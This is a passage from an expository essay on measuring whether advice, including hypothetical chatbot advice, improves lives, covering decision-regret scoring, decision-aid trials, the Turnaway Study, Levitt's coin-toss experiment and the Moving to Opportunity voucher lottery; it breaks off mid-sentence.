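An adviser can therefore help by finding out what happened to similar people, including those who regretted the choice, and telling the client how those people now spend their days. A chatbot could do this for far more decisions than any one friend could, but only if it drew on a fair sample. People who write online about leaving their jobs may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Even a fair sample of people who left would not show Ruth how her own life would have gone if she had chosen differently.

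## Regret as a measure of a decision

Decision regret is the later judgment or feeling that a different choice would have been better. Researchers ask about it in follow-up studies because the question is short and fits almost any decision. Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* defines it more narrowly, as "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision. People can have the judgment without the distress, for example if they calmly conclude that they should have bought a different house.

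### A sound decision with a bad result

Suppose Samuel, a warehouse manager of 52, has had back pain for two years. His surgeon tells him that among 100 patients like him who have an operation, 85 lose most of their pain, 10 are no better and 5 end up worse because of nerve damage. Among 100 who decline it, 30 recover anyway and 70 stay as they are. Samuel would rate his life 8 without the pain, 5 with it and 3 with nerve damage, so his expected ratings are:

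Operation: 0.85 × 8 + 0.10 × 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 7.45

No operation: 0.30 × 8 + 0.70 × 5 = 5.9

He has the operation and is one of the five patients with a bad outcome. He still made the decision well, using the same information and reasoning as the 85 patients who recovered. A man who declined the operation because of his horoscope would have made a bad decision, even if he then got better.

Samuel may wish the nerve damage had not happened, which is disappointment, or wish he had said no, which is regret. He may also feel both. Marcatto and Ferrante (2008) developed a questionnaire, *The Regret and Disappointment Scale*, to tell the two apart. According to Wikipedia's article on the scale, the questionnaire avoids both words because people define them differently. It asks whether people wish they had chosen differently, whether they wish events beyond their control had gone differently, and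 whether they feel responsible for what happened. Most studies of medical decisions use a simpler scale that doesn't separate bad luck from bad judgment.

### Scoring regret from 0 to 100

Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues published their validation of the Decision Regret Scale in 2003. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Agreement with the second and fourth statements indicates regret, so researchers reverse those answers by subtracting them from 6. They then subtract 1 from every answer, multiply by 25 and average the five results, as *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy* explains.

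| Statement | Samuel's answer | After reversing | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Neither agree nor disagree (3) | 3 | 50 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Agree (2) | 4 | 75 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Disagree (4) | 4 | 75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly agree (1) | 5 | 100 |
| The decision was a wise one | Agree (2) | 2 | 25 |
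| **Average** | | | **65** |

The scoring note in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions* tells researchers to add up the points, but they need to average them to get a score between 0 and 100.

Samuel scores 65 even though he thinks the decision was wise. Twenty of those points come from his answer about harm, which describes the outcome. Two people who made the same decision for the same reasons can therefore get very different scores.

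Researchers also disagree about what counts as a high score. The study of sleeve gastrectomy, a weight-loss operation, classed anything above 25 as moderate to strong regret. *The burden of choice*, which adapted the scale to ask doctors in China about their choice of subspecialty, classed anything below 34 as low. Because a score of 30 would count as moderate to strong regret in the first study but low regret in the second, averages and full distributions are more useful than labels.

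Most regret scores are low. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, the average was 11.7, with an SD of 15.1. Forty-three percent of patients scored 0, 45% scored between 5 and 25, and 12% scored 30 or more. Better advice could not have lowered the scores of those at 0, the lowest possible score.

### Decision aids improve choices without reducing regret

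Medicine has the largest body of trials in which researchers gave people help with a decision and later asked about regret. The help was usually a patient decision aid, which is a pamphlet, video or website that sets out the benefits and harms of each option and helps people work out which of these matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. The trials involved 71 decisions and compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

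The aids improved how people decided. Participants' knowledge rose by 11.9 points out of 100, and they were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40 in 100 people did so with usual care, about 70 would with an aid. The reviewers had only moderate confidence in this last result, which came from 21 of the trials.

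In 22 trials with 3,707 participants, decision aids hardly changed regret. People who used an aid scored 1.23 points lower (95% confidence interval 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher). Stacey and colleagues describe this as no difference and rate the certainty of the evidence as high. The interval rules out a large average benefit, but if typical scores are near the 11.7 points found in primary care, a 3-point drop, which the interval allows, would still cut regret by about a quarter.

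The aids may have had little effect on regret because there was little to remove, or because the treatments people chose led to similar results, so that a better-informed choice made little difference to how they fared. Regret may also be a poor measure of how well people decide. The pooled figures are not enough to separate these explanations. The reviewers treated regret as a possible side effect, and Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports the result as reassurance that the aids did no harm. That is a sensible use of the scale, but a trial that used regret as its only outcome would have missed most of what the aids achieved.

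### Five years of answers after an abortion

The Turnaway Study shows how people judge a major decision over time. Researchers recruited women who sought an abortion at 30 American clinics between 2008 and 2010, and interviewed them by telephone about a week later and then every six months for five years. *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years* reports that the recruits included 231 women whom the clinics turned away because their pregnancies were too advanced.

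*Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion* (Rocca, Samari and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the answers of 667 women who had an abortion. At every interview, about 95% said it had been the right decision for them. The researchers counted "don't know" as a no. Their statistical model, which adjusts for dropout and differences between the women, gave higher figures of 97.5% after one week and 99.0% after five years. Relief was the most common emotion throughout, but all the emotions faded, most quickly. At five years, average regret was 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and 6% of the women had mainly negative feelings about the abortion.

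In the model, 94.6% of women who had found the decision very difficult thought a week later that it was right, compared with 99.6% of those who had not found it difficult. By the fifth year, the figures were 97.9% and 99.8%. Women who thought their community would look down on them were also less likely to call the decision right in the later years. The opinions of people's communities can therefore affect how they judge a decision long after they make it.

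Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to take part, and 85% of those completed the first interview, so the study began with about a third of eligible women. About 72% of the 667 women gave an interview in the last two years. If 95% of those women thought the decision was right and every woman who had dropped out thought it was wrong, the true share would be 68%. That is very unlikely, because at the start the women who later dropped out gave similar answers to those who stayed. But the study could not detect regret that began after a woman left, and it had no answers from women who never joined.

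*The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* argues for more detailed scales and a more representative sample, and reports a survey of 1,000 American women aged 41 to 45. A yes-or-no question does hide differences between mild and strong approval. However, the survey used an online panel whose members volunteer to answer questionnaires for small rewards, so it has a selection problem too. It also asked many women to look back over a long period.

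The Turnaway results are good evidence against the claim that most women come to regret an abortion. They are much weaker evidence about whether the abortion improved the women's lives, because the 95% figure involves no comparison with women who did not have one. Rocca and colleagues left the women who were turned away out of this analysis because the question, whether the abortion was the right decision, applied only to women who had one.

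### Things done and things left undone

People can also regret what they didn't do. Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, proposed that actions cause more pain in the short term, but people regret inaction more in the long run. They tested this by asking people to judge the regrets of characters in short scenarios, and by asking others about their own regrets from two periods of their lives. If they are right, Ruth would be most likely to regret her resignation during the hard first months after it, while a colleague who never dared to leave would be most likely to feel regret years later.

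Regrets about action and inaction also involve different emotions. Kahneman suspected that long-term regrets about inaction were mostly wistful and did not trouble people much. He tested this in three studies with the original researchers, Gilovich and Medvec. In *Varieties of regret*, they report that regrettable actions mainly provoked "hot" emotions such as anger, while inaction could leave people either wistful or in despair. A single regret score would combine all of these emotions.

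Replications have only partly supported the time pattern. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated four of the original studies in a preregistered experiment with 988 people recruited online. Three held up with weaker effects and the fourth did not, so FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the result as mixed. According to Silicon Canals, the fourth study asked people about their own recent and lifelong regrets, and the balance between actions and inactions barely changed. That study most resembles following up real advice, so its failure matters more than the successes with scenarios.

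Even an uncertain pattern is a reason to measure regret more than once. In the invented trial of 1,000 people, 40% of those offered a session with an AI adviser left their jobs, compared with 30% of the others. Suppose regret in this trial follows the pattern Gilovich and Medvec described.

| | Average regret, leavers | Average regret, stayers | Everyone offered the session | Everyone not offered it |
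|---|---|---|---|---|
| After three months | 25 | 10 | 16 | 14.5 |
| After ten years | 10 | 20 | 16 | 17 |

The session appears to increase regret at three months and reduce it after ten years. The differences are so small that chance could easily produce them in a trial of this size. A company that tested its chatbot only at three months would have reason to make it advise people to stay where they are.

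The Decision Regret Scale may also fail to measure regret over inaction. The PhenX Toolkit recommends it for a distinct decision and warns that it is poorly suited to an ongoing process. Someone who puts off leaving a job for nine years may never have made a decision that the scale's five statements could refer to.

### Being glad afterwards

Not regretting a choice can seem to show that it was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines the version of this reasoning that people use before choosing: "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it." She thinks this is often good reasoning. Someone choosing between a well-paid job with an eighty-hour week and a job that leaves time for their family may realise they would be glad to have taken the second. They would be glad because that life would be better, so their expected gladness is evidence about which job to take.

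Harman's main counterexample is a girl of fourteen who is considering having a child. The girl can predict that she would love the child and would not wish the child away, but she still ought to wait until she is ready to be a mother. Harman argues that the mother could admit her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer the life that contains her child, so her gladness would not be a mistake caused by love clouding her judgment. But this preference depends on a love that she does not have at fourteen, so it gives her no reason to conceive then.

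Harman therefore rejects the general principle that people should already have any reasonable preference they reasonably expect to have later, as long as they will not be worse informed or worse at judging by then. The principle may be plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, but what people can reasonably prefer changes as their attachments change.

The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later. Harman replies that one option can still be much worse than the other. Comparing how glad she would be in each case does not show which is worse. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love that child intensely, whereas she would feel only mild satisfaction at having been prudent. A study that compared regret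 in the two situations would therefore rate having the fifth child as the better choice, when it is the worse one.

Harman says gladness is poor evidence when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from attachment to someone, or comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last can apply to careers. After four years of working for herself, Ruth may find it hard to imagine wanting an employee's life, whether or not resigning was good for her. The same problem affects advice from people who have already made a choice. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist.

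Harman leaves open whether, conversely, someone can reasonably regret a choice that was best in every way they should care about. Samuel's case is simpler, because his operation was the best choice only given what he knew beforehand.

People may also come to approve of a choice because they cannot undo it, much as the Texas voters warmed to a governor they had voted against. People who have sold a house or had an operation have at least as much reason as those voters to look for the good in what they now have. Someone who could still return to an old job may keep comparing it with the new one. If so, advice to do something irreversible could produce less regret than advice to try something out first, even if both led to equally good lives.

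### What low regret shows about advice

To judge whether they regret a decision, people have to compare their life with one they never lived. Let *y* be how well someone's life is going, *c* how well it would have gone under the other choice, and *ĉ* how well they imagine it would have gone. The real benefit of the choice is *y* − *c*, and the benefit they perceive is *y* − *ĉ*. Suppose Ruth resigned from her job and now rates her life 8. If she imagines it would be a 5 if she had stayed, she will think resigning raised it by 3 points and see nothing to regret. But if it would actually have been a 9, resigning lowered it by 1 point.

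An experiment on hiring shows that regret depends on what people know about the alternative. Participants narrowed a set of job candidates down to two and hired one, with a financial incentive to choose well. They later learned the hired candidate's true ability. Half also learned the rejected candidate's true ability, while the others saw only that candidate's original scores again. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022), participants reported more regret when they did not learn the rejected candidate's true ability. In most life decisions, people never learn how the option they rejected would have turned out.

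Regret scores are still useful as a check for harm. If many people who followed a chatbot's advice to stop a medicine said that the choice did them a lot of harm, the developers would have good reason to investigate before any trial was complete. But a low score is not evidence that the advice helped. In the primary care study, 88% of patients had little or no regret after ordinary consultations, so the same result among a chatbot's users would be unremarkable. Respondents also rate statements about the choice rather than the advice, so Ruth could be glad she resigned while believing that the chat did not influence her decision.

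Advice can even reduce regret without improving anyone's life. If Ruth goes back to the chatbot in her third month and it assures her that staying at the firm would have made her miserable, *ĉ* falls and so does her regret, even though her client still pays late.

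## Randomizing a major life decision with a coin toss

People who leave their jobs differ in other ways from people who stay, so comparing the two groups does not show what leaving did. When the economist Steven Levitt studied people facing hard decisions, those who made a change were younger, poorer, less educated and less likely to be married than those who did not. Differences he could not measure could bias the comparison in either direction. Leaving would look more beneficial than it is if leavers already had better jobs lined up, and less beneficial if they were gloomier by temperament.

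The comparison also measures an effect that few people need to know about. Levitt points out that forcing 500 randomly chosen couples to divorce would mostly show how divorce affects people who never wanted one. Someone who has been thinking about separation for a year needs to know how it affects people who were close to undecided. Levitt therefore had to find such people and randomly encourage some of them to make a change. He reported the result in a working paper, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), and then in a journal article of the same name (Levitt, 2020), which appeared in print in 2021.

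### Letting a coin decide

In January 2013 Levitt, who co-wrote the book *Freakonomics*, opened a website where people could toss a virtual coin to settle difficult decisions. He recruited participants through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit, another economics blog, and articles in *Forbes* and the *Financial Times*. In about a year the site had roughly 165,000 visitors and recorded 22,511 usable tosses.

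Visitors chose a question from a menu or wrote their own. They rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. About 30% also named someone, usually a friend or relative, who could answer surveys about them later. If visitors already seemed almost certain, the site pointed this out but let them continue. It then tossed the coin and asked them either to make the change within two months or to leave things as they were for at least that long. Heads usually meant change, and Levitt uses "heads" for every toss that called for a change.

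Two and six months later, Levitt emailed surveys to the participants and the people they had named. He asked whether the participant had made the change and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10. (In the journal article, he sometimes calls this a seven-point scale, but one of the averages he reports is above 7.) Participants knew they were in an experiment, but Levitt made its exact purpose hard to guess.

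Levitt asked people outside the experiment to rate how much each decision mattered. The ten questions that counted as important account for 8,026 of the tosses. The most popular were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), break up with a partner (1,686), return to education (1,203), start a business (893) and move (762). The other five were whether to quit smoking, have a child, propose, retire or adopt. The less important questions included whether to go on a diet, get a tattoo or grow facial hair. For the happiness analysis, he excluded questions that users wrote themselves and questions without a clear "stay as you are" option, such as which college to attend.

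After two months, 63% of people's actions matched the coin toss, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance if everyone had ignored it. Half of those who got heads, which meant making a change, had made one, compared with a quarter of those who got tails. The coin had much less influence on important questions, where only 56% of actions matched it. After adjusting for people's circumstances and their own predictions, Levitt estimated that heads raised the share who made an important change by 11 percentage points, and the share who made a less important one by 36. The World Economic Forum (2016) notes that most people would have done the same thing whichever way the coin landed.

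### From the toss to the effect of changing

Dividing one difference by another, as in the trial of the AI adviser, can reveal the effect of a change even when the coin only weakly influences who makes it. In an invented example, 2,000 undecided people toss a coin, and half get heads. Six months later, 60% of the heads group have made the change, compared with 40% of the tails group. Average happiness is 6.7 in the heads group and 6.5 in the tails group.

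If nobody does the opposite of what the coin tells them, there are three types of people.

| Type | Share | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change anyway | 40% | Change | Change |
| Stay anyway | 40% | Stay | Stay |
| Follow the coin | 20% | Stay | Change |

Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, but chance gives both groups about the same mix. People who would change anyway, or stay anyway, do the same thing after heads as after tails. If the coin affects happiness only through what people do, they add nothing to the 0.2-point gap, and all of it comes from the 20% who follow the coin. If changing makes them happier by *e* points on average, then

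0.20 × *e* = 0.2, so *e* = 1.0

In general, where *H* is a group's average happiness and *A* is the share of it that made the change,

effect of following = (H_heads − H_tails) / (A_heads − A_tails)

The top of the fraction is the intention-to-treat effect of the toss on happiness, and the bottom is its effect on behaviour. Economists call this fraction the Wald estimator.

For important decisions at six months, Levitt's estimate of the bottom was 0.112 and his estimate of the whole fraction was 2.153 points. Multiplying them gives a top of about 0.24, so the calculation is

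0.24 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15

The table shows the same calculation for his other main results. Its last column compares people who made a change with people who did not, regardless of how the coin landed.

| Decisions and timing | Effect of heads on changing | Effect of heads on happiness | Effect of following (95% interval) | Changers minus non-changers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important, two months | 0.111 | 0.06 | 0.55 (−0.42 to 1.52) | 0.78 |
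| Important, six months | 0.112 | 0.24 | 2.15 (0.88 to 3.43) | 1.01 |
| Less important, two months | 0.364 | −0.03 | −0.07 (−0.31 to 0.16) | 0.21 |
| Less important, six months | 0.295 | −0.02 | −0.08 (−0.46 to 0.30) | 0.19 |

People who made less important changes were slightly happier than people who did not, but the randomized coin tosses provided no evidence that the changes caused the difference. Important changes had no clear effect on happiness after two months but a very large one after six months. Levitt estimates the six-month effect at about one standard deviation in the working paper.

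These estimates describe undecided volunteers whose actions depended on the coin toss. On important questions, such volunteers made up about one in nine survey respondents. Participants tended to be young, male and highly educated, and most found the study through Freakonomics. Levitt thinks such people were unusually willing to follow the coin toss, but he finds it less clear why they would benefit more than others from a change.

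Levitt also asked at two months whether people had made the correct decision, scoring 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 for anything else. Making a change raised the score by 0.46 for important decisions and 0.29 for less important ones, but had not clearly made either group happier by then. A researcher who asked only this question would therefore have counted the diets and tattoos as successes.

### Why the figure for quitting a job is unreliable

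The most striking estimates are for single decisions, with happiness gains at six months of 5.2 points for quitting a job and 2.7 for breaking up. In *Randomised experiment*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours compares gains of this size to moving from one of the world's least happy countries to one of the happiest, but considers them more likely than not to be overestimates.

The formula becomes unstable when the coin hardly changes behaviour. Heads raised the share who had quit their jobs by only 7 percentage points at six months, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 13. Heads raised happiness by about 0.36 points. Dividing that by 0.13, the top of the interval, gives a gain of 2.8 points, and dividing it by 0.01, the bottom, gives 36. The coin had almost no influence on whether people had moved after two months, and the formula produced a gain of 56 points on a scale that goes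 up to 10. Levitt reports this figure with a standard error of 451, so the data contain effectively no information about the effect of moving at that date.

Levitt also estimated separate effects for 20 questions. At six months, only the effects of quitting a job and breaking up were statistically significant, and 20 tests would produce about one such result by chance alone. The combined result for important decisions is much more reliable because it uses 2,874 people and the coin toss had a stronger effect on what they did, but it does not show which of the ten decisions were worth making.

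### Did the happy ones reply?

The six-month result for important decisions uses about 36% of the tosses on those questions. Some people ignored the survey, and others never received it because the study had ended. The missing replies do not necessarily bias the estimate. If happy people are more likely to reply, but equally so after heads and after tails, both averages rise and the gap between them stays about the same.

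The estimate would be wrong if people told to change (heads) replied mainly when things had gone well. Suppose the coin has no effect on anyone's happiness, and in each group half the people rate their happiness 8.5 and half rate it 5. If 80% of the happier people in the heads group reply, but only 70% of everyone else does, the average among those who reply will be 6.87 for heads and 6.75 for tails. That false gap of 0.12 points is half the size of the gap Levitt found.

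Levitt used the friends' reports to look for this pattern. Among participants whose friends described them as happier than average at six months, 77% of those who got heads and 75% of those who got tails had replied themselves. Among those described as less happy, the figures were 66% and 63%. These figures show no sign of the bias, but the comparison includes only 478 people and has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so it could easily have missed the ten-point imbalance in the example. He did find the bias in the six-month answers about less important decisions.

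The friends' reports also showed that participants who had obeyed the coin on an important question were more likely to reply at six months (75%) than those who had not (68%). Levitt calculates that this difference in response rates may account for 25% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour. He thinks it could bias the happiness estimate in either direction. If the extra people who replied were typical, the estimate of 2.15 points would be a blend of the true effect and the ordinary 1.01-point difference between changers and non-changers, and so would be too low.

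### Could the toss itself affect happiness?

The formula attributes the whole difference in happiness to the change, but heads might also affect people who don't make the change, such as someone who stays in their job and negotiates shorter hours. Tails might also affect happiness, if someone who hoped for permission to leave resents being told to stay. Even a small effect of this kind could alter the estimate substantially, because the formula divides it by 0.112. If heads made everyone who got it 0.1 points happier without changing what they did, the estimate would rise by 0.1 / 0.112, or about 0.9 points.

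*Catalyzing decisions* (Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder, 2019) reports that tossing a coin strengthens people's feelings about their options, because they form a more vivid picture of the option that comes up. This biases Levitt's estimate only if heads and tails leave people feeling differently on average. Such a difference in mood would probably be largest soon after the toss, but at two months heads had raised happiness by only 0.06 points, so a passing change of mood is an unlikely explanation for the result. The timing is weaker evidence against slower effects, such as the negotiation over hours.

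People may also look at the coin and realise that they want the opposite. *This outcome feels right!*, a later study, finds that people's reactions to a toss reflect preferences they had already stated. A woman who is dismayed by heads and keeps her job would probably have kept it after tails too, so she counts as someone who stays either way and does not distort the calculation. The formula fails if some people do the opposite of whatever the coin indicates. Suppose 15% follow the coin and 4% defy it, so that heads raises the share who change by 11 percentage points. If changing makes the followers 1 point happier and the defiers 1 point less happy, the formula gives (0.15 + 0.04) / 0.11, or 1.7 points, instead of the 1 point the followers gained. Levitt's data cannot show how many people defy the coin, though there is no obvious reason to expect many.

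### Did people talk themselves into being happy?

People who have ended a relationship because a coin came up heads have a strong motive to believe that it was for the best. More people change after heads, so such self-persuasion would inflate the estimate. Levitt compared participants' own ratings with those of their friends, who had less reason to defend the decision. Among 323 people with both ratings at six months, those who had made an important change were 1.3 points happier than the others by their own ratings and 1.4 points happier by their friends' ratings.

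The agreement supports the ordinary comparison between people who made a change and people who didn't, but it doesn't test the estimate based on the coin toss. Levitt tried to repeat that estimate with the friends' ratings and got a standard error of nearly 3 points, too large to confirm or contradict the original result. He also concedes that participants may have misled their friends as well as him. The friends are also not a representative group, because the participants who named one were more committed to the experiment.

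Some participants may also have lied about following the coin. At two months, 61% said they had followed it on an important question, while their friends' answers implied 57%. At six months the two figures were almost the same. False claims would inflate the denominator of Levitt's estimate, so he would understate the benefit of changing.

### Should the undecided choose change?

*Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) quotes Levitt's advice, based on his results, that people should choose the option that represents a change whenever they cannot decide. He adds that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting".

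His argument starts from the standard economic theory of choice, in which people who weigh their options correctly and are still torn should do equally well on average whichever they pick. The people moved by the coin did better when they changed, so he infers that they had been too attached to the way things were. This inference assumes that people are trying to maximise their own happiness six months later. A father who is torn about leaving his marriage may already expect to be happier alone, and hesitate because of his children. He would be happier if he left, but he would still have weighed the decision correctly. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that the experiment provides no information about the effects on partners, children and colleagues.

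Levitt's rule is also broader than his evidence, because it applies to any undecided person, but less important changes made people no happier. The estimated effect of having a child was slightly negative and that of returning to education was almost exactly zero, both with wide margins of error. Income may also matter. In the working paper, the six-month gain from an important change was 3.1 points for people earning more than $50,000 a year and 0.6 for people earning less. The difference could be due to chance, but 80,000 Hours suggests that better-paid people can better withstand the disruption. A chatbot that gave Levitt's rule to someone with no savings would be relying on the weakest part of his data.

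Six months is also a short time to judge a career or a marriage. Ruth's third month was her worst and her fourth year was good, but a change can also start well and disappoint later, as marriage appeared to do in the German panel. Levitt cannot easily find out which is more common among his participants, because he has published the purpose of the experiment and no longer expects reliable answers from them. People would also have made some of the changes the coin prompted later anyway. As more of the tails group make their changes, the experiment increasingly compares changing early with changing late.

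Even if Levitt's estimate were exactly right, it would not justify advising everyone to quit. Imagine a company of 100 employees. Ten are torn and would gain 2 points by leaving, ten are about to leave anyway, and the other 80 like their jobs and would lose 1.5 points. If all of them followed advice to quit, the average change in happiness across the company would be

(10 × 2 + 10 × 0 + 80 × (−1.5)) / 100 = −1.0

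A coin toss is unlikely to make people who like their jobs quit, so an experiment like Levitt's would measure the 2-point gain but miss the losses these people would have if they quit. Researchers could randomize a chatbot's advice in the same way, but a persuasive chatbot might also convince some of the 80 who like their jobs to quit.

80,000 Hours calls the experiment good but not decisive evidence that people who are genuinely unsure should make a change, at least if they have higher incomes and are aiming for their own happiness. That seems about right for the direction of the effect, but too generous if it extends to quitting a job. Someone who has been stuck for months on a decision they could reverse has some reason to suspect they are being too cautious. They have much less reason to expect a gain of 2 points, let alone 5.

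## When short-run and long-run effects differ

Levitt's six-month follow-up left open whether the gain from an important change would later shrink, grow or turn into a loss.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the gap in life evaluation between the two groups of a randomized trial might change over time after three different pieces of advice.

| Pattern | 3 months | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
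|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect fades | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect appears late | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Effect changes sign | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

A researcher who measured outcomes only at three months would recommend the advice whose benefit fades, dismiss the advice whose benefit appears late, and withdraw the advice that does harm at first but helps later. After ten years, the recommended advice would be the only one of the three with no benefit.

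A gap between people who got the advice and people who didn't can close because those who got it adapt, or because the comparison group catches up. If people without the advice leave their bad jobs three years later, the gap closes, but those who got the advice still spent three fewer years in bad jobs.

Some of the best evidence on these patterns comes from lotteries for housing vouchers, money and preschool places. None of them tested advice alone, but researchers followed the participants for much longer than Levitt followed his.

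### A lottery for housing vouchers

Moving to Opportunity was an experiment by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. Between 1994 and 1998 it enrolled 4,604 low-income families with children who lived in public or subsidised housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, describe the three groups to which a lottery assigned them:

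- Families in the experimental group got a voucher towards private rent. For the first year they could use it only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%, and a local nonprofit helped them look for a home.
- A second group got an ordinary housing voucher, known as Section 8, which they could use anywhere.
- The control group got no voucher but could stay in public housing.

Families had four to six months to find a home and sign a lease. *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2012) reports that 48% of adults in the experimental group and 63% in the Section 8 group moved with their voucher. About three-quarters of applicants gave escaping gangs and drugs as one of their two main reasons for wanting to move, and only about 6% mentioned getting a job.

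A year after the lottery, the average control family lived in an area with a poverty rate of 50%, compared with 34% for families offered either voucher. After 10 to 15 years the gap had narrowed to about 3 percentage points, mostly because control families had moved to better areas on their own.

### Happier adults who earned no more

According to Chetty and colleagues, earlier studies of the experiment found that moving improved adults' health and their families' safety, but none found a significant effect on adults' earnings or employment. The five-year results disappointed many observers because higher earnings were a stated goal of the law that authorised the experiment. The five-year survey had no questions about overall happiness, so researchers could not tell from it whether the adults were happier by then.

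Ludwig and colleagues asked about happiness 10 to 15 years after the lottery. Their interviewers, who did not know who was in which group, spoke to 3,273 adults, an effective response rate of 90%. Adults offered a voucher were 0.098 SD happier (standard error 0.039) on a question with three possible answers, from "very happy" to "not too happy". That would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 54th percentile. Broad measures of physical and mental health also showed estimated improvements of 0.060 and 0.070 SD, but chance could explain either result. The researchers detected no effect on adults' economic circumstances.

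Only about half of the adults used their vouchers. If the offer had no effect on those who did not move, the gain for those who did was roughly 0.16 to 0.20 SD (0.098 divided by a take-up rate of 48% to 63%). The five-year survey had no matching question, so we cannot tell whether this gain appeared late or had been there for years.

### Children who moved young

The children's results looked disappointing even after 10 to 15 years. *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues) found no detectable effect on young people's schooling or physical health. Girls offered a voucher did better on some other measures, and boys did worse.

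Chetty and colleagues then linked the participants to federal tax records up to 2012. They matched 86% of the children who were under 13 at the lottery and 84% of the teenagers. The experimenters had collected the social security numbers needed for the match before the lottery, so the outcome could hardly affect who dropped out of the analysis. The table gives annual earnings between 2008 and 2012 for people aged 24 or older, and the effects of the experimental voucher.

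| | Under 13 at the lottery | Aged 13 to 18 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's average earnings | $11,270 | $15,882 | $14,381 |
| Effect of being offered the voucher | +$1,624 | −$967 | −$354 |
| 95% interval for that effect | $326 to $2,922 | −$2,641 to $708 | −$1,573 to $865 |
| Effect of moving with it | +$3,477 | −$2,427 | −$734 |

Children whose families moved with the voucher before they were 13 earned about 31% more than the control group's average. The offer of a voucher also raised the share of children in this age group who attended college between the ages of 18 and 20, from 16.5% to 19%. Among teenagers, the offer lowered college attendance by about 4 percentage points, a clearer sign of harm than the uncertain fall in their earnings.

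The researchers suggest that moving to a very different area disrupts a child's friendships and schooling, while each year spent there brings a benefit. If *d* is the cost of the disruption and *b* is the benefit of each year before the age of 18, then

effect of moving = *b* × years − *d*

The younger children were 8.2 years old on average at the lottery, which left 9.8 years of childhood, and the teenagers had 2.9 years left. Using the estimates in the table,

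3,477 = 9.8*b* − *d* and −2,427 = 2.9*b* − *d*

so *b* is about $860 and *d* about $4,900. On these figures a move pays off only if a child has at least 5.7 years of childhood left, and so is younger than about 12. This calculation illustrates the idea without testing it, because two unknowns can always fit two estimates. Chetty and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot rule out another explanation, that moving is simply more disruptive for teenagers.

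Researchers had already searched this experiment for effects by sex, race and city, and a search through enough subgroups will find an apparent effect by chance. Chetty and colleagues had a good reason to look at age, because a study of more than five million families had led them to expect larger gains for younger children. In a test that allowed for all the subgroups, chance alone would produce results this strong less than 1% of the time. The size of the gain is less certain, because the effect of the offer fell from $1,624 to $1,299 when they adjusted for small differences between the groups before the lottery.

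### What each follow-up would have concluded

| Years after the lottery | What researchers knew | What they might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Families offered vouchers lived in less poor areas | The vouchers help families leave the poorest areas |
| About 5 | Some signs of better health, but adults earned no more | The vouchers do not reduce poverty |
| 10 to 15 | Adults were happier, but young people had gained little | The vouchers help parents but not their children's prospects |
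| 14 to 18 | Children who moved young earned more as adults | Families should get vouchers while their children are small |

The earlier evaluators measured the children's earnings between the ages of 16 and 21. Chetty and colleagues found that at those ages, even children under 13 at the lottery earned $31 a year less if their families had been offered the experimental voucher, effectively no difference. The gain appeared as they finished their education and started work, and it grew through their twenties.

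Detecting the younger children's gains required separating them from the teenagers as well as waiting. An evaluator who used the same tax records but combined all the children would have found a gain of about $300, well within the range of chance, because the teenagers' losses offset the younger children's gains. Career advice might have similarly mixed effects if retraining helps people with thirty working years left and harms people with five.

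### Lottery winners in Sweden and Illinois

People often cite winning money as an example of an effect that fades. In *Lottery winners and accident victims*, Brickman and colleagues (1978) compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people who had not won. The winners were no happier, and they took less pleasure in several everyday events.

This comparison could easily have missed a real effect. According to World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, 48% of the winners did not respond. The controls lived in similar areas, but they were not losing players from the same draws. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, convert the result to a gain in happiness of 0.014 SD per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was about $1.18 million, or 11.8 times $100,000, so the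 implied effect of winning is

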